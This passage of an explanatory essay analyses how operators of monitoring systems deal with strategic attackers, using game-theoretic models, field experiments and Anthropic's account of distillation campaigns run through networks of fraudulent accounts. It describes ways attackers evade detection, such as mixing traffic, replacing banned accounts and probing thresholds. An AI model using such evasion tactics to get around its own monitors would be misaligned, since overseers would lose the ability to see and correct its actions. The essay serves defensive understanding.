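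Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, found a similar remedy for a ranger patrol that faces two equally likely types of poacher. If the rangers ignore deception, one type imitates the other and the rangers' average payoff is 0. A policy that makes the imitation unattractive raises it to just under 0.25. But for Stackelberg games in general, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard. Security games have enough structure that Gan, Guo and colleagues could find an efficient algorithm for their version of the problem.

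### Reacting late on purpose

The operator can also make deception less attractive by using what it learns only after a delay. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who discounts the future, so that a payoff *k* rounds from now counts for only *γ*ᵏ of its value. A discount factor *γ* of 0.9 could mean that he has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the game after each round. If his payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, the current round and all later ones are together worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

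If the monitor reacts to his behaviour *D* rounds later, he can influence only what comes after that, which is worth at most

*γ*ᴰ / (1 − *γ*).

The attacker's future gain is at most 10 with no delay, 9 if the monitor reacts in the next round, and about 0.05 if it reacts after 50 rounds. With the 50-round delay, he would never give up more than about 0.05 today for that gain, so his behaviour stays close to a myopic best response.

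The operator then needs a learning method that tolerates small deviations. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues propose Clinch, an algorithm that keeps a minimum coverage for every target and tests an allocation near the middle of those still possible. If the attacker chooses target A, then A needs at least about as much coverage as it had in that test. The algorithm raises A's minimum to that level, less a small margin in case the attacker's choice wasn't quite his best. Doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the number of tests. The bound for the best earlier method would grow eightfold, even with attackers who always chose their best target.

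The delay needed depends on the attacker's patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-round delay leaves up to 60 at stake, and reducing that maximum to 0.05 takes more than 750 rounds. If the fraud ring has a monthly discount factor of 0.9, its $47 a month is worth $474 without a delay. To make a $32 sacrifice unprofitable, the company would have to wait about 26 months before using what it learned.

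During those 26 months the company would keep paying $1.80 per user instead of $1.25, and it would gain nothing in return if the attackers were myopic all along. Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the attacker's payoffs come from an unchanging source, so that the loss from waiting is eventually small compared with the benefit. On a platform where attackers find a new trick every few weeks, two-year-old information may be useless. Delay seems more practical against attackers who expect to be gone soon, or where a round lasts minutes rather than a month.

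This kind of delay applies only to rule changes, so the operator can still stop whatever its existing rules flag. But a visible response to each flag also gives attackers information, so the operator has to decide separately how to respond.

### Blocks, bans, silence and warnings

Suppose an operator detects 100 spam accounts each morning, and each would send 1,000 messages a day if left alone. It can respond in several ways:

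| Response | Spam delivered after detection, per week | What the spammer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | None | Which accounts the monitor caught, and when |
| Ban every Sunday | 2.1 million messages | Which accounts, but not when |
| Remove messages silently | None | Nothing, unless he checks |
| Remove silently, then ban every Sunday | None | Which accounts, but not when, unless he checks |

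Waiting until Sunday hides the timing, but that doesn't help much if each account sent only one version of an advertisement, because the spammer can see on Sunday which versions were sent from the lost accounts. The 2.1 million messages would then have gained the operator only a few days.

Silent removal avoids this harm. It worked for a while in the Instagram experiments, where the services reacted to immediate blocks but not to delayed removals. It stops working when attackers check whether their messages arrive, as attackers on Facebook did with test accounts.

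With a warning, by contrast, the monitor reveals information deliberately. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) studies audit games in which the auditor decides, as each alert arrives, whether to warn the person who caused it and whether to investigate. An invented example shows why a warning can help. A hospital employee who looks at a celebrity's record gains 100 if no one investigates and loses 200 if an auditor does. The auditors have time to investigate 20% of such alerts, so his expected gain is 80 − 40 = 40 and he goes ahead. Deterring him would take an investigation rate of one in three.

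The system can also show a warning before the record opens. The warning appears in the 20% of cases that the auditors will investigate and in some that they won't, which make up slightly under 40% of all cases. Someone who sees it faces a chance of investigation just above one in three, so he backs out. If there is no warning, he knows that nobody will investigate and goes ahead. The share of cases in which someone goes ahead and isn't investigated falls from 80% to about 40%, with no extra auditors.

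The auditors have to keep to these proportions, because if they issued more empty warnings, the chance of an investigation after a warning would fall below one in three and employees would learn to ignore warnings. Since alerts arrive throughout the day, the auditors must also decide on each one before they know how many more will come. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, the auditor updates the probability of an investigation according to the type of alert and the time.

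An operator can go further and actively deceive attackers. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates software that poses as a victim and tries to get a scammer to reveal the bank accounts he uses. The scammer starts with a belief about how common such decoys are. After every reply, he updates that belief and decides whether to continue. He loses 5 for each turn he spends on a decoy and gains 100 when a real victim pays.

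As decoys rose from 5% to 80% of the simulated scammer's contacts, the share of conversations he abandoned rose from under 1% to 78%. His average profit turned negative when decoys made up between 55% and 60% of his contacts. But decoys became worse at collecting information: the share of decoys that obtained account details fell from 39% to 3.5%. An operator that wants information would therefore use fewer decoys than one that wants to make scams unprofitable. Satyam and colleagues based parts of the model on a real deployment, but tested the strategies only in simulation and caution that the thresholds are not forecasts.

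One clear advantage of decoys over silent removal is that the deception itself doesn't depend on classifying honest users correctly, because a scammer who contacts a decoy hasn't contacted a real person.

### What secrecy costs honest users

Suppose five of the 100 accounts the operator detects each day belong to honest people. If it removes messages silently until Sunday, these users lose a total of 105 days of mail each week without knowing it. A shop owner whose invoices disappear may conclude that her customers are ignoring her. She can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about, or fix a simple cause such as a link that the filter mistakes for phishing.

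The operator also loses information. If one in five wrongly banned users appealed, immediate bans would produce seven appeals a week that could reveal mistakes in the filter. Silent removal produces none, so the operator may believe its false-positive rate is lower than it is and set the threshold too strictly.

Honest users are also less likely than attackers to discover silent removal. A spammer with hundreds of accounts can easily send himself a test message, but few shop owners would think to do so. If silent removal lasts long enough, the people still unaware of it may be mostly honest users, which is a good reason to set a time limit.

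An operator can tell users about a decision without explaining it in full. "Your message contained too many links" would help a shop owner and a spammer equally. A notice that asks the user to confirm her identity reveals less, and confirming is far less of a burden for someone with one account than for someone with a thousand. The spammer still learns that the monitor caught him, so the operator has to weigh the value of that information to him against the benefit of correcting a mistake about an honest user.

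### Choosing a response by its predicted effect

Meta has built a system that makes part of this trade-off automatically. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue that an operator should choose the response that best balances the reduction in abuse against the harm to users, rather than aim only to classify accounts correctly. Their system can do nothing, end a suspicious session, log the account out everywhere, disable it temporarily or make the owner recover it. On Instagram it could also show a warning, require a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop software) or send a code by text message.

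For each account and each possible response, the system predicts future abuse and harm to the user from what happened to similar accounts. Suppose it predicts that a CAPTCHA would prevent 25 spam posts and block one legitimate post, while disabling the account would prevent 40 spam posts and block six legitimate ones. If a blocked legitimate post counts as much as two spam posts, disabling the account is better, with a net benefit of 28 rather than 23. If it counts as much as five, the CAPTCHA is better, with a net benefit of 20 rather than 10. The system adjusts these weights to keep the total harm to users within a set limit. It also keeps trying responses whose effects are uncertain, because otherwise it could not detect changes in their effectiveness.

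Wilson and colleagues tested the system against scraping, the automated collection of users' data. In 2023 they randomly assigned accounts that detection software had flagged as probably automated to either the new system or the existing rules. The new system reduced scraping by 59% over two weeks on Instagram, where each group had about 546,000 accounts, and by 4.5% on Facebook, where each group had about 495,000. They found no statistically significant increase in harm to users, measured by days of activity and bug reports, in either experiment.

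The gap exists mainly because the system replaced simpler rules on Instagram than on Facebook. Instagram's rules essentially disabled an account if its score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules already chose between disabling an account and sending it through recovery, depending on its age and history. Wilson and colleagues had also put less work into adapting the new system to Facebook. The three additional responses on Instagram may have helped too, though the paper does not give this as a reason. The 59% is therefore a gain over a simple rule, and it would be a mistake to expect as much on a platform whose rules are already good.

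The system can also correct some mistakes without an appeal. When a bug left Instagram users stuck in an identity check, their activity fell, and the system stopped choosing that check within two days. Engineers later noticed signs that the system was treating users of Instagram's mobile website too harshly, so they added a measure of activity on that site. Activity there then rose by 68%, while scraping fell by 12%, although this was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised test. Engineers had to notice this second problem themselves because the system can weigh only the harms it is set up to measure.

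Attackers adapted to at least one response. When Wilson and colleagues added the warning, scraping fell by 15% in a two-week experiment. The system chose the warning 13% of the time, but only 4% a month later, because some abusive traffic had begun to resume almost immediately after a warning. Unlike the hospital's warning, this one evidently didn't make continuing risky enough to deter those scrapers, who only had to acknowledge it to proceed.

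The system detected the change because its engineers retrain it every day. But daily retraining is the opposite of the delay that Haghtalab and colleagues recommend, and a forward-looking scraper with enough accounts might exploit it. If his accounts went quiet after every CAPTCHA, the system would learn that CAPTCHAs stop accounts like his and would disable fewer of those accounts. He could then scrape between CAPTCHAs at little risk. The system's training data comes from eight million accounts, so he would probably need a great many to have much influence, and none of the published case studies involves an attacker who tried this.

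## How far real attackers fit the model

Real attackers may be much simpler than a scraper who feigns good behaviour to mislead Meta's system. Calling an attacker strategic implies that he responds to incentives, learns from detection, and chooses whatever maximises his payoff. An attacker can do the first two without doing the third.

To test whether attackers respond to incentives, a researcher has to change the gain from an attack, its cost or the chance of detection, and see whether the number of attacks changes. Random assignment helps, because attacks also rise and fall for other reasons. Testing for learning means following the same attackers over time to see whether their behaviour depends on what they have observed. A drop in attacks after a wave of bans isn't enough to show learning, since there may just be fewer attackers left. The Instagram experiments, in which services reacted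 to visible blocks but not to delayed removals, are good evidence of learning.

The claim that attackers maximise their payoffs is the hardest to test, because the researcher also needs to know the payoffs of the options the attacker turned down. For example, whether a spammer was right to quit after losing three accounts depends on whether a fourth would have made or lost him money.

The argument against setting a threshold from past attack rates depends only on the first claim. Models of attackers who search for a hidden threshold also depend on the second. The prediction that attacks will stop when a company raises its detection rate from 49% to 51% depends on all three.

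### Inspectors and fish vendors

Some of the best evidence comes from Chilean street markets. Chile bans catching and selling hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries authority to randomise its inspections during the 2015 ban. The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between markets on fixed days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits. A vendor caught selling fresh hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

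The researchers measured illegal sales by sending surveyors who posed as ordinary shoppers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The inspectors did not know about the study. In some areas the authority also used an information campaign to ask consumers not to buy hake in September.

The model behind the experiment gives a vendor three options: sell openly, sell in some disguised way, or don't sell. Let *v* be his gain from selling, *Ω* the fine, *θ* the chance of an inspection as he estimates it, *c* the cost of the disguise and *g* the chance that it saves him from a fine. His expected payoffs are

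selling openly: *v* − *Ωθ*

selling in disguise: *v* − *Ωθ*(1 − *g*) − *c*

not selling: 0.

Suppose he gains $30 a day from hake. With a fine of $200, selling openly is worthwhile if he puts the chance of an inspection below 15%. If hiding the fish costs him $5 in lost business and saves him from 60% of fines, selling is worthwhile up to a chance of about 31%. Each inspection raises his estimate of *θ*, which discourages him, but it also teaches him what inspectors overlook, which raises *g* and encourages him.

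The table gives the change in the share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign:

| Treatment | Fresh hake on display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Information campaign | −13.3 | −13.1 |
| Inspections | −17.8 | −13.0 |
| Both | −17.9 | −13.9 |

Vendors clearly changed what they displayed in response to incentives. The effects on all hake sales are less certain, and none of the three is statistically significant at the 5% level. The columns differ because vendors used two tricks. Some kept the fish out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, which the rules did not allow but inspectors tended to tolerate. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh.

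Once the inspections began, nobody in markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected circuit used either trick, and neither did vendors who faced only the information campaign. The campaign made selling less profitable by reducing demand, so those vendors had nothing to evade. A monitor's operator can similarly choose between catching more attacks and making successful attacks less valuable.

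Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also randomised the timing of the inspections. Inspections on a predictable schedule reduced sales of all hake by 6.0 points, a drop that could easily be chance. Inspections on an unpredictable schedule reduced them by 19.2 points, and the difference between the two schedules is statistically significant. This supports the argument for random checks made by the games about where a monitor looks.

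The evidence on learning is more mixed. Inspected vendors used the tricks more each week, and by the end of the month nearly 70% of the inspected stalls still selling hake hid or froze it. Vendors also sold more in markets where they had not met an inspector. In uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one, about 4% of vendors used the tricks, so some had probably learned from other people's inspections. But the researchers did not specify their tests of learning before the experiment, and the authority chose which market in each circuit to visit. The 70% also excludes vendors who had stopped selling hake, so part of the increase may be due to the change in which vendors were counted.

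More surprisingly, weekly inspections reduced sales by 16.2 points, while twice-weekly inspections reduced them by only 7.0. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned to evade inspections sooner when inspections were more frequent. This is possible, but the gap could well have arisen by chance (p = 0.28). Their model allows more frequent inspections to either raise or lower sales in the short run, so neither result would have counted against it. In their simulations, the more frequent schedule does worse for a time and then better again in the long run.

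The experiment provides little evidence about whether vendors maximised their payoffs. A rough calculation suggests that many who sold openly were making a mistake. For a vendor who works four days a week, the fine equals eight days' earnings. Even if all his earnings come from hake, he would lose money on average by selling it openly when the daily chance of a fine is above one in eight. One random inspection a week would make that chance one in four. Yet about 30% of the inspected stalls still selling hake at the end of the month displayed it. Some of these vendors may have known that no inspector would come that day, while others may have misjudged the risk.

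### Measuring what it costs to change

The Chilean study shows that people disguise what they do, but not how hard each disguise is for them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty directly in a Nairobi experiment, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how the owners used their phones. They modelled the app on those of Kenyan lenders, which use such data to decide how much a person may borrow.

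In the first phase, the app paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour a week. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. From the responses the researchers estimated a manipulation cost for each behaviour, assuming that the cost rises with the square of the change:

cost = ½ × *k* × (change)².

Someone who receives *r* cents per action then gains most by adding *r*/*k* actions. Paid one cent per text message, with a *k* of 0.03, a person sends about 33 extra messages. They earn 33 cents and cost about 17 cents' worth of trouble. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimates for all the behaviours, including these:

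| Behaviour | *k*, in cents | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text message | 0.03 | 33 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Lengthening the average call by a second | 3.1 million | almost none |

Facebook's engineers described the same pattern from experience, saying that people can easily change what they do themselves but not what others do to them. Averages and measures of variation were also harder to shift than simple counts. People found indirect methods too, and those whom the app paid for missed incoming calls sent more text messages, perhaps asking their friends to ring.

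In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. Some users saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them. The researchers compared a standard formula with a robust one fitted to the behaviour they expected after people adapted. Disclosure worsened the standard formula's performance by 23% and the robust formula's by 9.3%.

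The robust formula mainly has to deal with differences between people. If everybody responded by sending 33 extra texts, the formula could subtract 33 from every count and lose no information. But people at the 90th percentile of skill at manipulation found it twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a high count might mean either a high income or skill at gaming the app. The robust formula puts less weight on behaviours where the two are hardest to tell apart.

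These results support the first claim and partly support the third. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the assumed cost formula implies. However, people seemed to respond less when the app deducted money for an action than when it paid for one. Someone who maximised his payoff would treat a deduction of three cents per call much like a payment of three cents for each call avoided, unless cutting back was harder for him than doing more. If attackers also respond less to deductions than to payments, a penalty may deter them less than a payoff calculation suggests.

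Neither the Chilean nor the Kenyan study involves professional attackers. The Chilean vendors had stalls to protect and neighbours who knew them. The researchers invited the Kenyan participants to change their behaviour, and nobody punished them for it, so the experiment cannot test learning from detection. A professional would probably also find cheaper methods, such as software that sends the texts. It is reasonable to use the Kenyan study's ranking of the costs, but not their size.

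Björkegren and colleagues repeat one story about a professional, which Bloomberg reported in 2015. A fraudster spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, each producing a different record of phone use. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. If the story is accurate, he fits the model of a forward-looking attacker well, first gathering information and then using it all at once. He may not be typical, though, because successful schemes make better news than clumsy ones.

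### Distillation campaigns

Professional attackers rarely take part in experiments, so most evidence about them comes from the companies they attack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

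According to Anthropic, the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through resellers who run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

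The clearest sign of a response to incentives came from the MiniMax campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, almost half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A newer model's answers are more valuable as training data, so a model of the attacker that includes payoffs would predict this shift, while one that treats attacks as a fixed random process would not.

Replacing banned accounts is weaker evidence of learning, because a reseller who buys new accounts whenever old ones close may have learned nothing about why they closed. Mixing the traffic and using many types of account suggest that someone was trying to avoid detection, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the campaigns changed their methods after bans.

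It is also hard to tell whether the attackers maximised their payoffs. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in the same patterns at the same times, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. The attackers may have been careless, or a ban may have done them so little harm that a better disguise was not worth the effort. To tell which, we would need to know how much a ban hurt them and how much effort a better disguise would have taken.

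Bans might add little to an attacker's costs. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. If every account were eventually banned and cost $10 to replace, bans would add about 1.5 cents per exchange. Banning every account after 100 exchanges would raise this to 10 cents, as would raising the replacement cost to $67. Anthropic reports neither the price of the accounts nor how many it banned, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

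If a reseller owns the accounts, it bears the loss when one closes and can spread that loss over all its customers, so the company behind the distillation may notice only a slightly higher price. A penalty on accounts then works like a small tax on the attack, which may reduce the volume but is unlikely to stop it. Anthropic says it has tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters most often exploited. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. This would lower the gain from an attack, much as the campaign against hake lowered the gain from selling it.

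All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the announcement includes no response from the companies it names. Anthropic competes with those companies and uses the announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It says other companies in the industry confirmed some of its attributions, but it does not publish the underlying data. It could also describe only the campaigns it detected, and a better-hidden one might have behaved differently.

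### Attackers who make mistakes

An obvious objection to all these models is that people misjudge risks, act on impulse and copy others. Quantal response is a way to include such errors. In a quantal response model, people are more likely to choose an option the better it is, but they don't always choose the best one. In the most common version, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power *λ* × payoff, where e is about 2.72 and *λ* measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. With a choice only between attacking, for a payoff of *u*, and staying away, for zero,

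probability of an attack = 1 / (1 + e^(−*λu*)).

If *λ* is zero, people choose at random. As *λ* grows, their choices approach perfect maximisation of the payoff. At 0.05 per dollar, every $20 added to the payoff multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7.

In the payment company example, a fraud is worth 80 − 160*q* to the attacker, where *q* is the detection rate, and 5% of users are potential attackers. With *λ* at 0.05, the results are as follows:

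| Detection rate | Attacker's payoff | Probability of an attack | Company's cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48 | 0.92 | $3.86 |
| 50% | $0 | 0.50 | $2.47 |
| 57% | −$11 | 0.36 | $2.38 |
| 60% | −$16 | 0.31 | $2.39 |
| 75% | −$40 | 0.12 | $2.94 |

With perfect maximisers, attacks would stop at a detection rate just above 50%, and the company would pay about $1.25. Here attacks decline gradually, with the deterrence threshold in the middle of the decline. The company's best choice is a detection rate of about 57%, and it still pays nearly twice what it expected. But its exact choice matters less, because any rate from 50% to 65% costs within about 12 cents of the best one. With perfect maximisers, a rate slightly below 50% would nearly triple the cost.

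Errors have a larger effect on plans that depend on nearly equal payoffs. In the two-queue example, checking queue A 62% of the time and queue B 38% of the time left the attacker with payoffs of 0.8 from A and 2 from B. An attacker who maximises his payoff always chooses B, and the operator loses 24.8. With *λ* at 0.05, an attacker chooses A, where he does more damage, 49% of the time, and the loss rises to about 31. Checking A about 70% of the time would make A clearly worse for the attacker and reduce the loss to 28.5.

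The main difficulty is estimating *λ*. The company could do this by trying two detection rates. If 5% of users are potential attackers, and 2.5% of users attack at a detection rate of 50% and 1.55% at 60%, the attack probabilities are 0.50 and 0.31, which give a *λ* of 0.05. But the company would have to know how many users are potential attackers and count the attacks it missed.

Attacks could also decline gradually if nobody makes mistakes but attackers differ in what they gain, so each has a different threshold. The totals could be the same in both cases. At a detection rate of 60%, either every potential attacker attacks in about one month out of three, or the same 31% attack every month and the others never do. In the first case, clearer warnings might help by correcting people's mistakes. In the second, they would change little, but identifying and excluding the persistent 31% would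 end the attacks. A company can tell which case it faces if it can recognise the same people from month to month.

Quantal response also treats errors as permanent, which seems doubtful for people who attack for a living. Someone who keeps losing $40 per fraud will either notice or run out of money, so experienced attackers are probably more sensitive to payoffs than beginners, at least where they can see the results of their attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers use simple tactics. This is consistent with both error-prone and profit-maximizing attackers, since a simple tactic that works is often the most profitable one.

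### When the operator does not know the payoffs

A different objection is that the operator doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, even if the attacker maximises them perfectly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) criticise game theory for assuming common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. They consider this unrealistic in security, where both sides try to hide information. Models with several types of attacker relax the assumption only partly, because both players must still agree on how likely each type is.

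Adversarial risk analysis advises only one side. The operator first describes the attacker's decision as it appears from outside, including what he might want, know and be able to do. It then assigns probabilities to his possible payoffs and beliefs. For each possible defence, a computer uses these probabilities to draw many attackers at random and calculates what each would do. The share who choose a particular attack becomes the operator's estimate of that attack's probability, and the operator picks the defence with the best average result.

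Suppose the payment company thinks that a fraud brings in $100 with a probability of 70% and $150 with a probability of 30%. The deterrence threshold is 50% in the first case and about 62% in the second. The company's expected costs are:

| Detection rate | Chance that attackers attack | Expected cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 50% | 30% | $1.98 |
| Just above 54% | 30% | $2.14 |
| Just above 62% | 0% | $1.92 |

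The company should choose the highest rate, although the lower gain is more than twice as likely. The middle row, which is the deterrence threshold for the average gain of $115, is the worst of the three because it adds false alarms without deterring anyone new. If the chance of the higher gain were below about 27%, the company would do better with a rate just above 50%.

The attacker's beliefs can also be uncertain. If he acts without seeing the detection rate, the company has to estimate what he thinks it is. That may depend on what he thinks the company expects him to do, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues continue this reasoning until the company has no more information to add, at which point it can use a distribution that favours no particular answer.

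One experiment illustrates the danger of ignoring attackers. A standard spam filter was run on a public collection of emails, and a simulated spammer added one word that is common in legitimate mail. The share of spam the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, and overall accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. This is a fair demonstration of the problem, but it does not test whether an operator could guess a real spammer's payoffs well enough to solve it.

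Those guesses are the method's weak point. An operator that is confident and wrong will choose a bad defence, and may never discover a motive to which it assigned zero probability. The method also assumes that the attacker maximises his expected payoff, so it accounts for the operator's ignorance but not the attacker's errors. The operator could combine the two approaches by giving each simulated attacker a value of *λ*.

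The Kenyan data give some idea of how accurate the guesses need to be. As well as measuring manipulation costs in the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues estimated them by asking people hypothetical questions. The answers greatly understated the differences between behaviours. In the experiment, calls were about 14 times as costly to change as text messages, but in the survey only 1.4 times. Even so, a formula for income based on the survey would have captured most of the benefit. The researchers' model predicted the following typical errors in the payments once people knew the formula:

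| Formula | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.88 | $4.99 |
| Robust, with costs from the survey | $3.64 | $4.99 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.59 | $4.98 |

For intelligence, there was hardly any damage to prevent, so better estimates of how hard each feature is to fake made almost no difference. These are predictions from the fitted model, not field results, but they suggest that an operator can benefit from knowing roughly which features are easy to fake, even without accurate estimates for any of them.

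### Attackers whom no penalty deters

Rios Insua and colleagues list attackers' possible goals, which range from making money to damaging a reputation or causing deaths. Some of these attackers will accept almost any risk of detection, because the deterrence threshold approaches 100% when the gain is very large or the attacker has almost nothing to lose. If an attacker values a successful attack at $10,000, pays $20 to prepare it and loses $60 if caught, the threshold is 99.2%, and the payment company would have to flag 98% of its benign users to reach it. The threshold also approaches 100% for someone who attacks from stolen accounts, because the penalty falls on the account owners.

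The fixed random process criticised earlier is a reasonable model for such people, since their number doesn't depend on the detection rate. Most monitors probably face a mixture. Suppose 5% of the company's users might attack. Four-fifths of them are profit-seekers with a threshold of 50%, and the rest, 1% of all users, attack whatever the detection rate. A detection rate just above 50% still deters the profit-seekers. The company then pays about $1.74 per user, of which 50 cents comes from the attacks it cannot deter.

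The company could go wrong by relying on its records, which show a steady attack rate of 1%. From that rate, the usual calculation gives 10% as the cheapest detection rate, at a cost of $0.95. But if the company switches to 10%, the profit-seekers return and the actual cost is $4.54. The attackers still visible under a good deterrent are those who don't respond to it, so they are a poor guide to what the others would do without it.

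The company could find out how many attackers of each kind it has by randomly assigning different detection rates to different groups of users, as the Chilean authority did with its inspections. The attacks that continue in the strictest groups give an upper limit on the number of people it cannot deter. But an attacker with accounts in several groups may move to the most lenient one, as the vendors moved their sales to markets without inspectors. The strict groups would then look safer than they would be if the company applied their rate to everyone. Assigning one rate to each whole region or payment type would reduce this problem if attackers find it hard to switch between them.
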